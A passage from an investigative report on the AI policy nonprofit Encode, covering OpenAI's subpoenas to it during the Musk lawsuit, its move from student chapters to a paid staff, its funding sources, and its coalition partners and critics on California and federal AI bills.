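| All documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| Musk's involvement in an open letter asking OpenAI for transparency | Yes |
| All documents about a February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other bid | No |

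Other critics received similar demands. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that someone knocked on his door in Oklahoma with a subpoena and that his organization received an identical one. They requested the names of the group's funders and everything it had about OpenAI's governance, but did not mention SB 53. Johnston said that in practice this meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

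Encode sent OpenAI a formal objection and handed over nothing. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Calvin said he had heard nothing since. Kwon similarly said that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He added that the period for gathering evidence was over. Calvin also said that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its wider conduct in gathering evidence against Musk. That was not a ruling on the subpoenas to Encode, and no judge appears to have ruled on them.

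### Intimidation or routine procedure?

Calvin waited until October 10, after Newsom had signed SB 53, to go public because he did not want the bill to become a story about Encode and OpenAI. He accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to "intimidate their critics" and to suggest that Musk was behind every one of them. According to Calvin, Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Calvin conceded that someone might have defended the subpoena as made in good faith if OpenAI had asked only about Musk and Encode's funders, but he objected to the demand for private messages about a bill that legislators were still debating.

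Kwon replied the same day. He wrote that Encode was one of the first outside groups to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved, he said, because it was surprising for an AI safety group to side with Musk. He called subpoenas a routine step that carries no accusation or penalty. He also said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that OpenAI's law firm had told him someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. In a later post about the SB 53 request, he said lawyers ordinarily ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower set.

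Kwon's explanation accounts well for the questions about Musk. An organization that joins a lawsuit, even as an amicus, can expect the other side to ask who is behind it. Encode had stated in its filing that only it and its lawyers had paid for the brief, but OpenAI did not have to take Encode's word for that. The Future of Life Institute had funded Encode, and Musk had donated to the institute in 2015, so OpenAI could reasonably ask about an indirect connection.

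The explanation doesn't work for SB 53, a transparency bill that has nothing to do with whether Altman broke a promise to Musk. If OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind Encode's work on the bill, its lawyers could have asked only that, as they did about the open letter. The Midas Project also had no part in the lawsuit, though Kwon said it had run a campaign supporting Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

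Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only suggested ways to make the bill fit with other rules. But OpenAI had asked Newsom's office to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin argued that this might have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from important parts of the law.

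OpenAI clearly asked for more than its stated purpose required. It may have been trying to frighten Encode, or its lawyers may have been aggressive and asked for everything they could think of. The documents don't show which, and the timing fits either explanation. August was critical for SB 53, but Revanur said the lawsuit was also reaching a decisive stage.

Some people inside OpenAI were uneasy regardless of the motive. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that he was possibly risking his "whole career" by saying "this doesn't seem great." He agreed that Musk was out to get the company but warned it against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

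### What it cost

Encode had three full-time employees at the time, not including Revanur, who was still in college. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Revanur told Qureshi that the staff worried about OpenAI getting their texts and about private conversations with legislators leaking, and had to take unplanned security measures. This was in the last weeks of negotiation over SB 53, when they had little time to spare.

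The damage does not seem to have lasted. Encode handed over no documents, and the bill passed. Calvin's thread got six million views, and Revanur thinks it introduced many people in the AI world to Encode. She called the subpoena stressful but also "a really exciting validation" that powerful people were taking Encode seriously. A smaller group might have reacted differently. Johnston said the demand might have worked on him if he had been a little less experienced or more easily intimidated.

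### Did Encode yield?

After the dispute, Encode posted a much friendlier statement about OpenAI, and Qureshi read some of it to Revanur in their 2026 interview. Encode had written that it was reasonable for OpenAI to have "concerns about collusion," that the company wanted to be "a force for good" and received disproportionate criticism, and that its success was "critical to American dominance." Qureshi said this looked like appeasement by people who had been badly shaken, and asked why Encode had not kept up the pressure.

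Revanur replied that she had wanted to expose one alarming incident without ending the relationship with OpenAI. Encode meets OpenAI's lobbyists in every state where it supports a frontier bill, and she wanted to be able to work with them later. She also pointed out that the same statement had said OpenAI fell well below the standard it should hold itself to.

Calvin had already allowed that questions about Musk might be legitimate, so the concession about collusion was not a complete reversal. The praise, however, seems to have been an effort to placate the company. But Encode kept speaking out, and in November 2025, a month after his thread, Calvin signed the statement warning that "public advocates will take notice" if OpenAI neglected its mission.

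Revanur says relations with OpenAI have since "improved quite a bit," and thinks later events partly vindicated her approach. Her main example is Illinois, where OpenAI supported a bill requiring third-party audits after opposing audits in California. She told Qureshi that many OpenAI employees had sympathized with Encode over the subpoenas and that those relationships remain good. She still criticizes the company's political operation, describing some of its activities as "pretty shady" and accusing OpenAI of trying to have it both ways over Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked Alex Bores.

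She thinks OpenAI changed its position because employees noticed its lobbying and complained, outside groups kept up the pressure, and executives realized that fighting every regulation was making the public angrier. She also suggested that being a "good faith" critic may have made companies more willing to listen to Encode, but she gives conciliation little of the credit. Calvin's thread, from which employees learned what the company's lawyers had been doing, may have done more to change OpenAI's position than the friendly statement that followed.

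## Whom does it speak for, and who pays for it?

For most of its history, Encode claimed to speak for young people and cited the size of its student network to support this claim. By August 2026, its home page no longer called it youth-led or mentioned chapters or members. Foundations that support young activists paid for much of its early work, but the largest known grants came later, from funders concerned with catastrophic risk.

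### Counting the students

The membership figures below probably all come from Encode itself, since nobody else could count its members. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, published the October 2023 figure. The latest figure comes from Encode's *Our Chapters* web page, which was still online in November 2025.

| Date | Reported size | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
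| Summer 2020 | Revanur and 15 other teenagers | Mic |
| June 2021 | More than a dozen chapters in the United States | The Christian Science Monitor |
| December 2021 | 250 members in over 35 states and 25 countries | Mic |
| May 2023 | 600 students from 40 countries | The Williams Record |
| October 2023 | Over 600 students in over 40 states and 30 countries | InfluenceWatch |
| June 2024 | Over 1,000 students in over 40 states and 30 countries | EFF |
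| November 2025 | 1,300 students in over 40 states and 30 countries | Encode |
| August 2026 | No figure for members; ten staff | Encode |

The Williams Record may have confused countries with states, since InfluenceWatch gave 40 states and 30 countries five months later. Membership then roughly doubled in two years, while the numbers of states and countries stayed the same. Existing chapters may have grown, or the group may have updated one figure but not the others.

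Joining took little effort. On the application form for one Encode Justice chapter, students ranked three teams and wrote at least three sentences about their first choice. They needed no experience. The policy team drafted proposals, the advocacy team lobbied for them, and the education team developed lessons on AI ethics. So members had volunteered to do something, beyond joining a mailing list. But it is unclear when the group stopped counting students who had lost interest or left for college. If it never did, the membership total would have risen every year even if the number of active volunteers had not.

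Members do not seem to have elected their leaders. Kashyap, a high school student, told Boston University's antiracism center that he joined after facial recognition software at his school misidentified him. He ran the Illinois chapter and "was eventually promoted to global chapter director," overseeing more than 40 chapters. At the end of 2021, the executive team consisted of 12 high school students and three college students, but Mic did not report who had chosen them.

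Ordinary members could influence policy by drafting proposals, but there is no public record of members voting on the group's most important decision, to take up catastrophic risk. A group that holds no elections cannot claim a mandate from its members, or from the millions of young people who never joined. Many advocacy groups work this way, and it doesn't make their arguments worse.

### What the volunteers did

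Some students, like Kashyap, joined because an algorithm had wronged them, but others had no grievance. *Uploaded and Encoded*, an article in the school newspaper The Lambert Post, describes a student named Martha who joined because a friend loved the club and it combined computer science with social justice. "I was just like sure why not?" she said. Revanur told Mic that most members had known little about algorithmic injustice before they joined. Many learned about the subject through the group, so their membership is weak evidence that they already shared its views.

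In June 2024, the North Carolina chapter's leader told EFF that the chapter had lobbied the town of Cary to adopt the American Civil Liberties Union's model law on police surveillance, and had asked state legislators for a bill on young people's data privacy and social media addiction. The chapter had also collected students' testimony about surveillance in schools, and hoped to campaign on how surveillance affects immigrants.

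All of this was close to the group's original agenda, while its national leaders were campaigning for SB 1047. Among the other chapters, New York's worked with the New York Civil Liberties Union, France's sent recommendations on AI governance to the European Commission, and California's held a summit on AI startups at UC Berkeley. The surveillance work in North Carolina suggests that Encode later had so little to show on surveillance partly because some of the people working on it were chapter volunteers, and Encode stopped relying on them.

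These accounts come from students who were still involved, speaking to sympathetic interviewers. They explain why people joined, but not why anyone left or whether the chapters objected to the national group's new priorities.

### From chapters to a paid staff

Revanur told Qureshi that networks of unpaid students were "really, really hard" to build, and that the political results did not justify the work. The North Carolina interview is consistent with this, since the chapter's leader listed several campaigns but no law that had passed because of them.

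The work in state capitals had also changed. Amending a frontier AI bill takes someone who can read a new draft the day it appears and knows which legislator to call. A student who is in class most of the day can seldom do that. Encode hired people with government experience instead, according to the staff biographies it published in 2026. Seve Christian, its director of California policy, spent seven years working in the state legislature and was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53. Brian McGrail, its senior policy counsel, clerked for two federal judges and advised the deputy secretary of commerce.

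McGrail and Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, had worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047. Among other employees, Ben Snyder had researched biosecurity policy, and Jesse Rothman had directed a task force on AI at the Council on Criminal Justice. Rothman's experience is the closest to Encode's original cause, but at Encode he manages coalitions on AI safety legislation.

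The students were once proud of being different from this kind of organization. A member's testimonial on the old Encode Justice website contrasted its grassroots work with AI policy groups "cloistered away in Silicon Valley or DC." Encode now has ten employees, seven of whom work in Washington.

Encode is still "youth-led" in the sense that young people lead it, but high school students no longer run it. Revanur, its president, was 19 and Adam Billen, one of its two co-executive directors, was 22 when they gave an interview in 2024 that Encode reprinted, so both are still in their twenties. Encode's website names no board members whose ages might settle the matter. In 2023, Revanur told The Williams Record that the group should stay "in the hands of a true young person" and that she would soon pass it on, but she was still president three years later.

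Encode described itself as "youth-led" in press releases in late 2024. In August 2026 it called itself a "small advocacy team," which is more accurate. The chapters seem to have faded without an announcement. In November 2025, Encode was still inviting students on its website to start new ones, and EFF still listed the North Carolina chapter among its allies. By May 2026, Revanur was speaking of the volunteer network in the past tense. Some chapters may still meet, but Encode no longer presents them as part of its work.

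### A stake is not a mandate

The students' best argument was that they would live with the consequences of AI longer than the people writing the laws. "In the future, we have the most to lose," Revanur told The Christian Science Monitor in 2021. This is a good reason for legislators to listen to young people, but legislators can't infer from it what young people want. A student who fears unemployment and another who hopes AI will cure a parent's illness may want opposite laws, even though they have the same stake in the future.

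Revanur's youth had other advantages. She was still in high school when many of the disputes among AI's critics took shape, so she had no old positions to defend. Her age also attracted the press, which repeated Politico's description of her as "the Greta Thunberg of AI." When Encode Justice and 25 other groups won grants from a fund for young activists in 2023, Prince Harry and Meghan Markle congratulated them on video. Hopelab, one of the fund's backers, later wrote that the couple's surprise appearance to some of the winners brought national and international coverage. Such publicity can help an advocate get a meeting with a senator, but it isn't evidence that other young people agree with her.

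In the 2024 interview, Revanur said the group found out what young people wanted by asking them in workshops it ran in high school and college classrooms. The workshops had reached more than 15,000 students by April 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites the group's own website. These students are a poor sample of young people, because the group could only hear from classes whose teachers had invited it, and students who have just spent an hour learning about the dangers of AI are likely to sound worried about it.

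A poll of a random sample would be better evidence. It could show whether 20-year-olds want AI regulated, but it would not settle much about the details of a law, because few of them will have a firm view on whether a developer should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors, agreed with critics that the American public's opinions on AI were still weakly held.

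Billen's impression in 2024 was that young people felt deepfakes and disinformation most directly. He said they were also thinking about AI at work and in school, autonomous weapons, and whether what they were studying would still be relevant in 10 or 15 years. Encode's 2026 list of achievements matches some of these concerns, including a deepfake law and a policy on nuclear weapons. The largest gap is jobs, which are not on the list. If Billen was right, Encode's main work on frontier models reflected what its leaders thought young people needed more than what young people had asked for.

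That is a respectable position, because people can be in danger from something they rarely think about. But it depends on how strong the arguments about catastrophic risk are, and the number of students in the network doesn't make them stronger. Revanur seems to accept this. She told Qureshi that people's views on AI are too varied, and often too "ill-formed," for anyone to claim to be "the voice of the people."

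### The known grants

Encode names its main funders but does not say how much each gave or when, so the known amounts come from the funders. For some years, the group also had no separate public accounts. InfluenceWatch reported in 2023 that Encode was a project of Future Incubator, a program that handles money and paperwork for youth groups. Such a project normally appears in its sponsor's tax return and does not file its own. The group has since become a corporation that can receive grants directly, but no tax return in its own name appears to be public yet.

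Encode's main early funder was the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, according to InfluenceWatch. In February 2023, the network and ten partners launched the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund with $1.5 million for youth-led groups, according to Omidyar Network's *First of Its Kind Fund to Power Youth Leadership in Responsible Technology* (2023). Prince Harry and Meghan Markle's Archewell Foundation was one of the partners. Encode Justice was in the first group of recipients, according to Hopelab's *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million* (2023), and won another grant two years later, according to Susan Crown Exchange's *RT Youth Power Fund Selects New Cohort of Youth Leaders* (2025).

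The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute focus instead on catastrophic and existential risks. Their grants are listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and in the Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025). Both funders describe these amounts as recommended, so the final payments may have differed.

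| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, We Are Family Foundation, Princeton Prize in Race Relations | Unknown |
| August 2023 | Youth Power Fund | A share of $2 million, which averaged about $77,000 per group |
| Late 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $50,000 |
| February 2025 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 |
| February 2025 | Youth Power Fund | Between $50,000 and $125,000 |
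| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $516,000 |
| Unknown | Heising-Simons Foundation | Unknown |

The two safety funders gave $816,000. The Youth Power Fund says its awards range from $50,000 to $125,000, so its two grants came to $250,000 at most. At least three-quarters of the money from these three funders therefore came from the two safety funders. The safety share of Encode's whole budget could be quite different, because this calculation leaves out gifts from Omidyar, Heising-Simons and individual donors.

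Encode's funding from youth philanthropy may also have stopped. Encode was not among the 24 groups that the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund (2026) chose that April. The fund did not say why, and Encode may not have applied. But Encode now had a professional staff in Washington, which made it a less obvious choice for a youth fund than the volunteer network it had been in 2023. The fund's 2025 announcement still described Encode as "a global network of volunteers," in wording almost unchanged from 2023.

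### Did the money change the agenda?

The dates somewhat support the view that the money followed Encode's change of agenda. Encode warned Congress about catastrophic risk in an October 2023 letter with the Future of Life Institute, and took up SB 1047 early the next year. Its first known grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund came in the second half of 2024. The Future of Life Institute lists its grant to Encode under 2024, also after the joint letter.

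This sequence makes it unlikely that either grant caused Encode's shift to frontier AI safety. The group may still have expected its new subject to attract money, and an earlier gift could still be discovered. Both funders also gave "general support," which Encode could spend on any of its work. A grant for a particular frontier AI bill would have been stronger evidence that a donor was setting the agenda.

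Donors can have a large influence without giving orders, by choosing which groups grow. Encode had three full-time employees besides Revanur when OpenAI served its subpoenas in August 2025, and a staff of ten a year later. The safety grants probably helped pay for that growth. If so, the funders helped make Encode a professional group working mainly on frontier models, even if Encode came up with all its own ideas.

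The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whose money paid for Encode's grant, decides how far to rely on each evaluator and can adjust the result. In 2025, six evaluators sat on a main panel, three on a freedom panel and three on a fairness panel. The freedom panel accounted for $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 and the main panel for $12,000. The fairness panel recommended nothing for Encode, as in 2024.

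Encode was founded to oppose biased algorithms, yet it got nothing from the evaluators concerned with fairness. Those evaluators had much less money to give, however, and also passed over most of the other applicants. The fund said the distinctions between panels meant less that year because evaluators had crossed them so often.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had published OpenAI's list of demands, served on the freedom panel in both years. In his guide for donors, he praised Encode for achieving a lot "on a shoestring budget" with volunteers, and thought it had earned the right to turn professional. He worried that youth organizations tend to take up left-wing causes and that Encode might turn "mostly to AI ethics concerns," but he still considered it worth the risk.

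This is the best available evidence for the charge of donor influence. Mowshowitz was one of twelve evaluators, and nothing suggests that he told Encode what to work on. But he saw something close to its original cause as a danger to the investment, and his panel supplied nearly all of its largest known grant. His guide was public, so Encode's leaders could have read it.

InfluenceWatch has the opposite worry, stressing that the "left-leaning" Omidyar Network paid for the early work. OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk was behind Encode. These critics can't all be right about who controls the organization, and its variety of funders gives it some protection, since losing one would not necessarily close it.

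### What the independence policy leaves out

Encode's main reply to such suspicions is a "strict policy", announced on its *Donate* page, against taking money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. The policy excludes the donors with the most obvious reason to weaken the laws that Encode works on, including OpenAI and Sam Altman.

An engineer at OpenAI could donate to Encode. Encode says that ordinary staff at every frontier AI company have given it money because they want their industry regulated. Treating staff differently from executives makes sense because executives decide what a company lobbies for and most engineers do not. But rank is only a rough guide to financial interest. An early employee may own more stock than a recently hired executive, and could profit from a law that is harder on a competitor. Encode's policy sets no public limit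 on what such an employee can give.

The policy does not mention investors either. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, so Encode's largest known grant was funded by someone with a stake in a frontier AI company. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute, so Encode's two safety funders are not entirely separate. Anthropic supported the Illinois audit law, which could add to suspicion of Encode. But the law binds Anthropic as well as its competitors, and Tallinn was funding work on existential risk long before Anthropic existed.

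Encode may also have received corporate money indirectly through the Youth Power Fund, whose backers included Pinterest by 2025. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms that host users' pictures, as Pinterest does, to remove sexual deepfakes. Encode campaigned for that law anyway, so there is no sign that Pinterest gained anything.

If Encode extended the policy to everyone who has invested in an AI company, and to every fund with a corporate backer, it might lose much of its known income. It would lose much less by publishing the date and amount of each large gift. Outsiders could then check whether a change in Encode's positions came before or after a gift, which they can now do only for the few grants that funders have disclosed themselves.

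## Which organizations in each camp worked with it, and which objected?

Groups from both camps have worked with Encode, but the safety groups have worked with it more closely. They have co-sponsored its bills and given it money, and two of Encode's lawyers used to work for one of these groups. Algorithmic justice groups worked closely with Encode's students in 2020 and 2021, but since then they have mostly co-signed letters with Encode against federal preemption. A researcher at one algorithmic justice group criticized a bill that Encode Justice co-sponsored. No group in either camp appears to have publicly criticized Encode by name.

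### The joint letters

The table lists the most informative letters. Nobody keeps a complete record, so there are probably others.

| Date | What the signers wanted | Who else signed | Did Encode sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | A no vote on Proposition 25 | Color of Change, Stop LAPD Spying Coalition | Yes |
| May 2022 | A finished AI Bill of Rights from the White House | Center for AI and Digital Policy | Yes |
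| October 17, 2023 | Attention from Congress to AI's current harms | Human Rights Watch and 86 others | No |
| October 25, 2023 | A federal license covering both bias and catastrophe | Future of Life Institute | Yes, as co-author |
| November 10, 2023 | More action on immediate harms | Tech Oversight Project, Public Citizen, Fight for the Future | Yes |
| March 18, 2024 | A federal AI Safety Institute that keeps working on present harms | Data & Society, ACLU, AI Now Institute | No |
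| November 21, 2024 | Passage of pending federal AI bills | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Policy, a software trade association | Yes |
| Late 2024 | House votes on two deepfake bills | Americans for Responsible Innovation, RAINN, Public Citizen | Yes, as co-leader |
| April 2025 | Continued nonprofit control of OpenAI | Geoffrey Hinton, Margaret Mitchell, Marc Rotenberg | Two staff members did |
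| May 19, 2025 | Rejection of the ten-year moratorium | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Data & Society | Yes |
| May 21 and June 28, 2025 | The same, to protect children | Common Sense Media, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | Yes, as co-leader |
| November 19, 2025 | No preemption in the defense bill | AI Now Institute, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | Yes |
| May 21, 2026 | No deal by Representative Trahan to preempt state laws | American Federation of Teachers, Future of Life Institute | Yes |
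| June 18, 2026 | Rejection of the Great American AI Act | AI Now Institute, Data & Society | No |

Encode Justice's choices in late 2023 don't fit neatly into either camp. That October it co-wrote the licensing letter but did not sign the civil rights letter. On November 10 it joined the Tech Oversight Project (2023), a critic of large technology companies, and 17 other groups in praising Vice President Kamala Harris for drawing attention to discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes and facial recognition. They agreed with Harris that AI's harms were "not only hypothetical" and welcomed the new federal AI Safety Institute, so a group worried about catastrophe could sign without contradicting itself.

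Signing would have been more awkward in March 2024, when 21 groups wrote to the commerce secretary, whose department ran that institute. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), one of the organizers, published their letter as *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future begins with how we address algorithmic harms now* (2024). According to Data & Society, the groups were responding to a focus on "speculative" existential risks among some people in industry and government. They accepted that new dangers deserved some attention but not "at the expense of" work on existing harms, and noted that budget cuts might force hard choices. They also argued that methods for testing today's software would later help with new threats, such as an AI system hijacking critical infrastructure. Encode Justice, which was co-sponsoring SB 1047 that year, may have disagreed with the letter's priorities, or it may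 never have seen the letter.

That November it signed with very different partners. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) joined Encode Justice, the Future of Life Institute and eight others in asking congressional leaders to finish several AI bills before the session ended. The bills would have supported AI researchers, funded work on testing standards and required federal agencies to evaluate their own use of AI. The signers warned of fraud, bioweapons and "misaligned autonomous AI agents" but did not mention discrimination.

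The threat of preemption then brought the camps together. In May 2025 Encode signed *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter organized by the activist group Demand Progress and posted by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The signers listed dangers of unregulated AI, including rents set by algorithm, civil rights violations and help with biological weapons. They acknowledged they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill. Six months later, Encode signed another Demand Progress letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), which concerned the annual defense bill (NDAA). Ten of the 21 groups behind the March 2024 letter also signed it, including AI Now, Data & Society and Mozilla.

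These groups had answered an invitation from Demand Progress, not Encode. Encode says it "built and still run[s]" the coalition against preemption, but the letters suggest there were several overlapping coalitions with different organizers. Its claim best fits the child safety groups, whose opposition it helped organize. Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led 77 organizations against the moratorium in May 2025, according to Common Sense Media (2025), and more than 140 by late June, according to Encode (2025).

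### How much is a signature worth?

Organizations can sign on in a few minutes, and organizers do not always check the lists closely. California's official list of SB 53's supporters names Encode three times, as "Encode," "Encode AI Corporation" and "Encode Justice." Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* lists the "Minnesota House of Representatives" as a signer, presumably because one of its members filled in the form.

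Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups sent a letter against the Great American AI Act in June 2026, according to Radio Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Encode is not on the list, although its partners Economic Security California Action and the Young People's Alliance are. Its absence does not show that it supported the bill or had fallen out with the signers. Americans for Responsible Innovation is also missing, and it was running advertisements against the bill at about that time.

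A group's actions are stronger evidence that it trusted Encode when they required work, money or risk. The next table ranks the known signs of trust by how much each one required, though the order is a matter of judgment.

| Sign, strongest first | Frontier safety side | Present harms side |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsoring a bill together | Center for AI Safety Action Fund (SB 1047); Secure AI Project (SB 53) | Economic Security California Action (both bills) |
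| Making a legal complaint together | None known | Young People's Alliance and Tech Justice Law Project (Replika) |
| Defending Encode under attack | Zvi Mowshowitz, Helen Toner | Unclear |
| Giving money | $816,000 from two safety funders | At most $250,000 from the Youth Power Fund, plus unknown gifts |
| Supplying staff | Nathan Calvin, Brian McGrail | Jesse Rothman, from a criminal justice group |
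| Registering support for SB 53 | Redwood Research, Center for AI Policy | TechEquity Action, Oakland Privacy |
| Signing the same letter | Future of Life Institute | Leadership Conference, AI Now Institute |

Both California frontier bills had a sponsor devoted to AI safety, but none devoted to algorithmic justice. Economic Security California Action comes closest, but it works mainly on economic inequality. The Replika complaint shows trust between Encode and groups focused on present harms, since each group had to stand behind accusations against a company. But the complaint concerned manipulative chatbots and false advertising, not discrimination.

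In 2021, the ACLU of Massachusetts was organizing school protests with Encode's students. No algorithmic justice group is known to have worked that closely with Encode since it took up catastrophic risk.

Most of Encode's staff ties are also to the safety side. Calvin and McGrail both came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Calvin had also worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the Berkman Klein Center. Rothman previously worked for the Council on Criminal Justice, which is not an algorithmic justice group. Experienced safety advocates evidently consider Encode a good place to work, but people in the safety camp who think well of Encode are partly judging their own former colleagues.

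The list of SB 53's supporters gives the clearest comparison between the camps. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named about 40, many of them safety groups. The others included TechEquity Action, Oakland Privacy, the Service Employees International Union's California branch and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The center was the only one of the 21 groups behind the March 2024 letter to register support.

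None of the 21 registered as an opponent, and every opponent on the list was a business group. Some of the 21 work mainly in Washington and may rarely take positions on California bills. Ten of them joined Encode four months later to defend the states' power to pass AI laws, though they had not campaigned for the frontier law that Encode wanted California to pass.

### "The most noise for God knows what reason"

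The clearest objection from the algorithmic justice side came from Alex Hanna, then head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit created by former members of Google's ethical AI team. After California's legislature passed SB 1047, Hanna told CalMatters (2024) that the bill "got the most noise for God knows what reason" and that lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. She wanted them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, and to hold government contractors to standards on potentially discriminatory technology.

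Hanna criticized the legislature and the bill, but CalMatters reported no comment from her on Encode Justice. She was asking for something close to what the students had campaigned for three years earlier, a federal ban on government facial recognition.

A bill from the same legislative session is a good test of her complaint. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 would have made developers assess their systems for discrimination and send the results to California's Civil Rights Department. It would also have banned discriminatory AI in areas such as housing, insurance and health care, with fines of $25,000 per violation. A Senate committee narrowed the bill to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it.

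SB 1047 probably didn't cause AB 2930 to fail, though it got more attention than any other AI bill that year. The legislature had time for more than one AI bill, since it passed more than a dozen that session. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against AB 2930, and nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed it, including Blue Shield of California, Pfizer and the dating company Bumble. SB 1047 applied to only a handful of developers and faced narrower opposition.

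Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies technology and marginalized workers, blamed AB 2930's failure on the power of tech companies. But Hanna's point about attention still holds. If the unions and actors who lobbied for SB 1047 had put the same effort into AB 2930, Bauer-Kahan might have saved more of it. It is unclear whether Encode Justice supported her bill.

TechEquity, which campaigns on technology and economic fairness, took a different view from Hanna. It had lobbied for AB 2930, and its chief program officer, Samantha Gordon, said the bill's failure left "gaping holes" in California's rules. But she called the passage of SB 1047 important progress, and TechEquity's political arm later supported SB 53. This is the best evidence that a group focused on present harms could sincerely want Encode's frontier bills, because TechEquity had just lost a bill of its own in the same legislature.

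Encode does not appear to have answered Hanna's objection directly. *The RAISE Act*, Encode's defense of New York's frontier bill, rebutted 12 "misleading" claims, none of which was that the bill ignored discrimination. Encode expected these claims to come from industry associations and groups that "ideologically oppose all regulation." Hanna, who wanted more regulation, fits neither description.

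Encode came closest to answering Hanna's complaint when it replied to people who wanted to regulate the misuse of AI instead of its development. It called the two approaches "complementary, not contradictory," and pointed out that governments regulate both how companies make cars and how people drive them. Likewise, a state that passes a frontier law can still regulate hiring software. But Hanna's complaint was about which law legislators and advocates spend their time on, and Encode has spent its time on the frontier law.

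Despite the disagreement, DAIR signed both of Demand Progress's 2025 letters alongside Encode. This is some evidence that DAIR's researchers saw Encode's bills as a poor use of attention, but not as a reason to refuse to work with the group.

### Objections from safety advocates

Two people on the safety side have questioned Encode by name, and neither was hostile. Zvi Mowshowitz worried that it might turn mostly to AI ethics, but still thought it worth funding. In their interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi pressed Revanur about weak state laws and Encode's friendly statement on OpenAI. Interviewers are supposed to raise objections, so her questions don't show that she or her organization shared them.

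Some safety groups want much more than Encode has asked legislators for. The Future of Life Institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute has still funded Encode, so it evidently does not object to modest laws. PauseAI, which organized protests at Meta and OpenAI, also endorsed SB 1047. Its head, Joep Meindertsma, told CalMatters he worried that governments' desire to win the AI race would undermine the new bills.

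A safety advocate could cite the concessions in SB 53 as evidence that Encode compromised too much. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill also gained an exemption for false statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. Another concession blocked local regulation of frontier models, so Encode was co-sponsoring a state law that preempted cities and counties while campaigning to stop Congress from preempting the states. Little was lost in practice, because few cities could supervise an AI company, but the concession suggests that Encode would accept some preemption in exchange for a law.

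On May 21, 2026, Encode and 46 other groups urged Representative Lori Trahan in a letter to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws" (Tech Oversight Project, 2026). But a week later, Revanur was open to a federal law if it was strong enough. In July, Calvin welcomed Trahan's FRONTIER Act as an improvement, though it still overrode some state rules.

Encode's description of the bill as an improvement was not an endorsement, but Trahan could reasonably have concluded from it that Encode's real position was more flexible than the letter it had signed. Americans for Responsible Innovation was more critical of the bill but did not publicly accuse Encode of breaking ranks, and apparently no one else did either.

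### Industry's criticism

Trade associations have criticized the frontier bills in much more detail than either camp has. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that the bill would stifle innovation and discriminate against startups. A coalition of free-market groups objected in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* that developers would have to guarantee, before training a model, that nobody could misuse it. Such a guarantee would have been impossible, but the final bill required only reasonable safeguards. According to CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California also wrote letters against the bill.

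The Chamber of Progress told legislators in a letter that SB 53 would make companies prepare for "hypothetical risks" rather than demonstrable harms. The letter also attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the July 2025 text, so that part was out of date or mistaken. The California Chamber of Commerce compared publishing a company's cybersecurity practices to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online, but SB 53 let companies redact anything that would endanger their security.

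In its better argument, the California Chamber repeated Newsom's objection to regulating models by size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom's working group had also recommended using computing power only as a first filter, if at all. But a law that covered dangerous models of every size would apply to the small companies that other critics of these bills said they wanted to protect.

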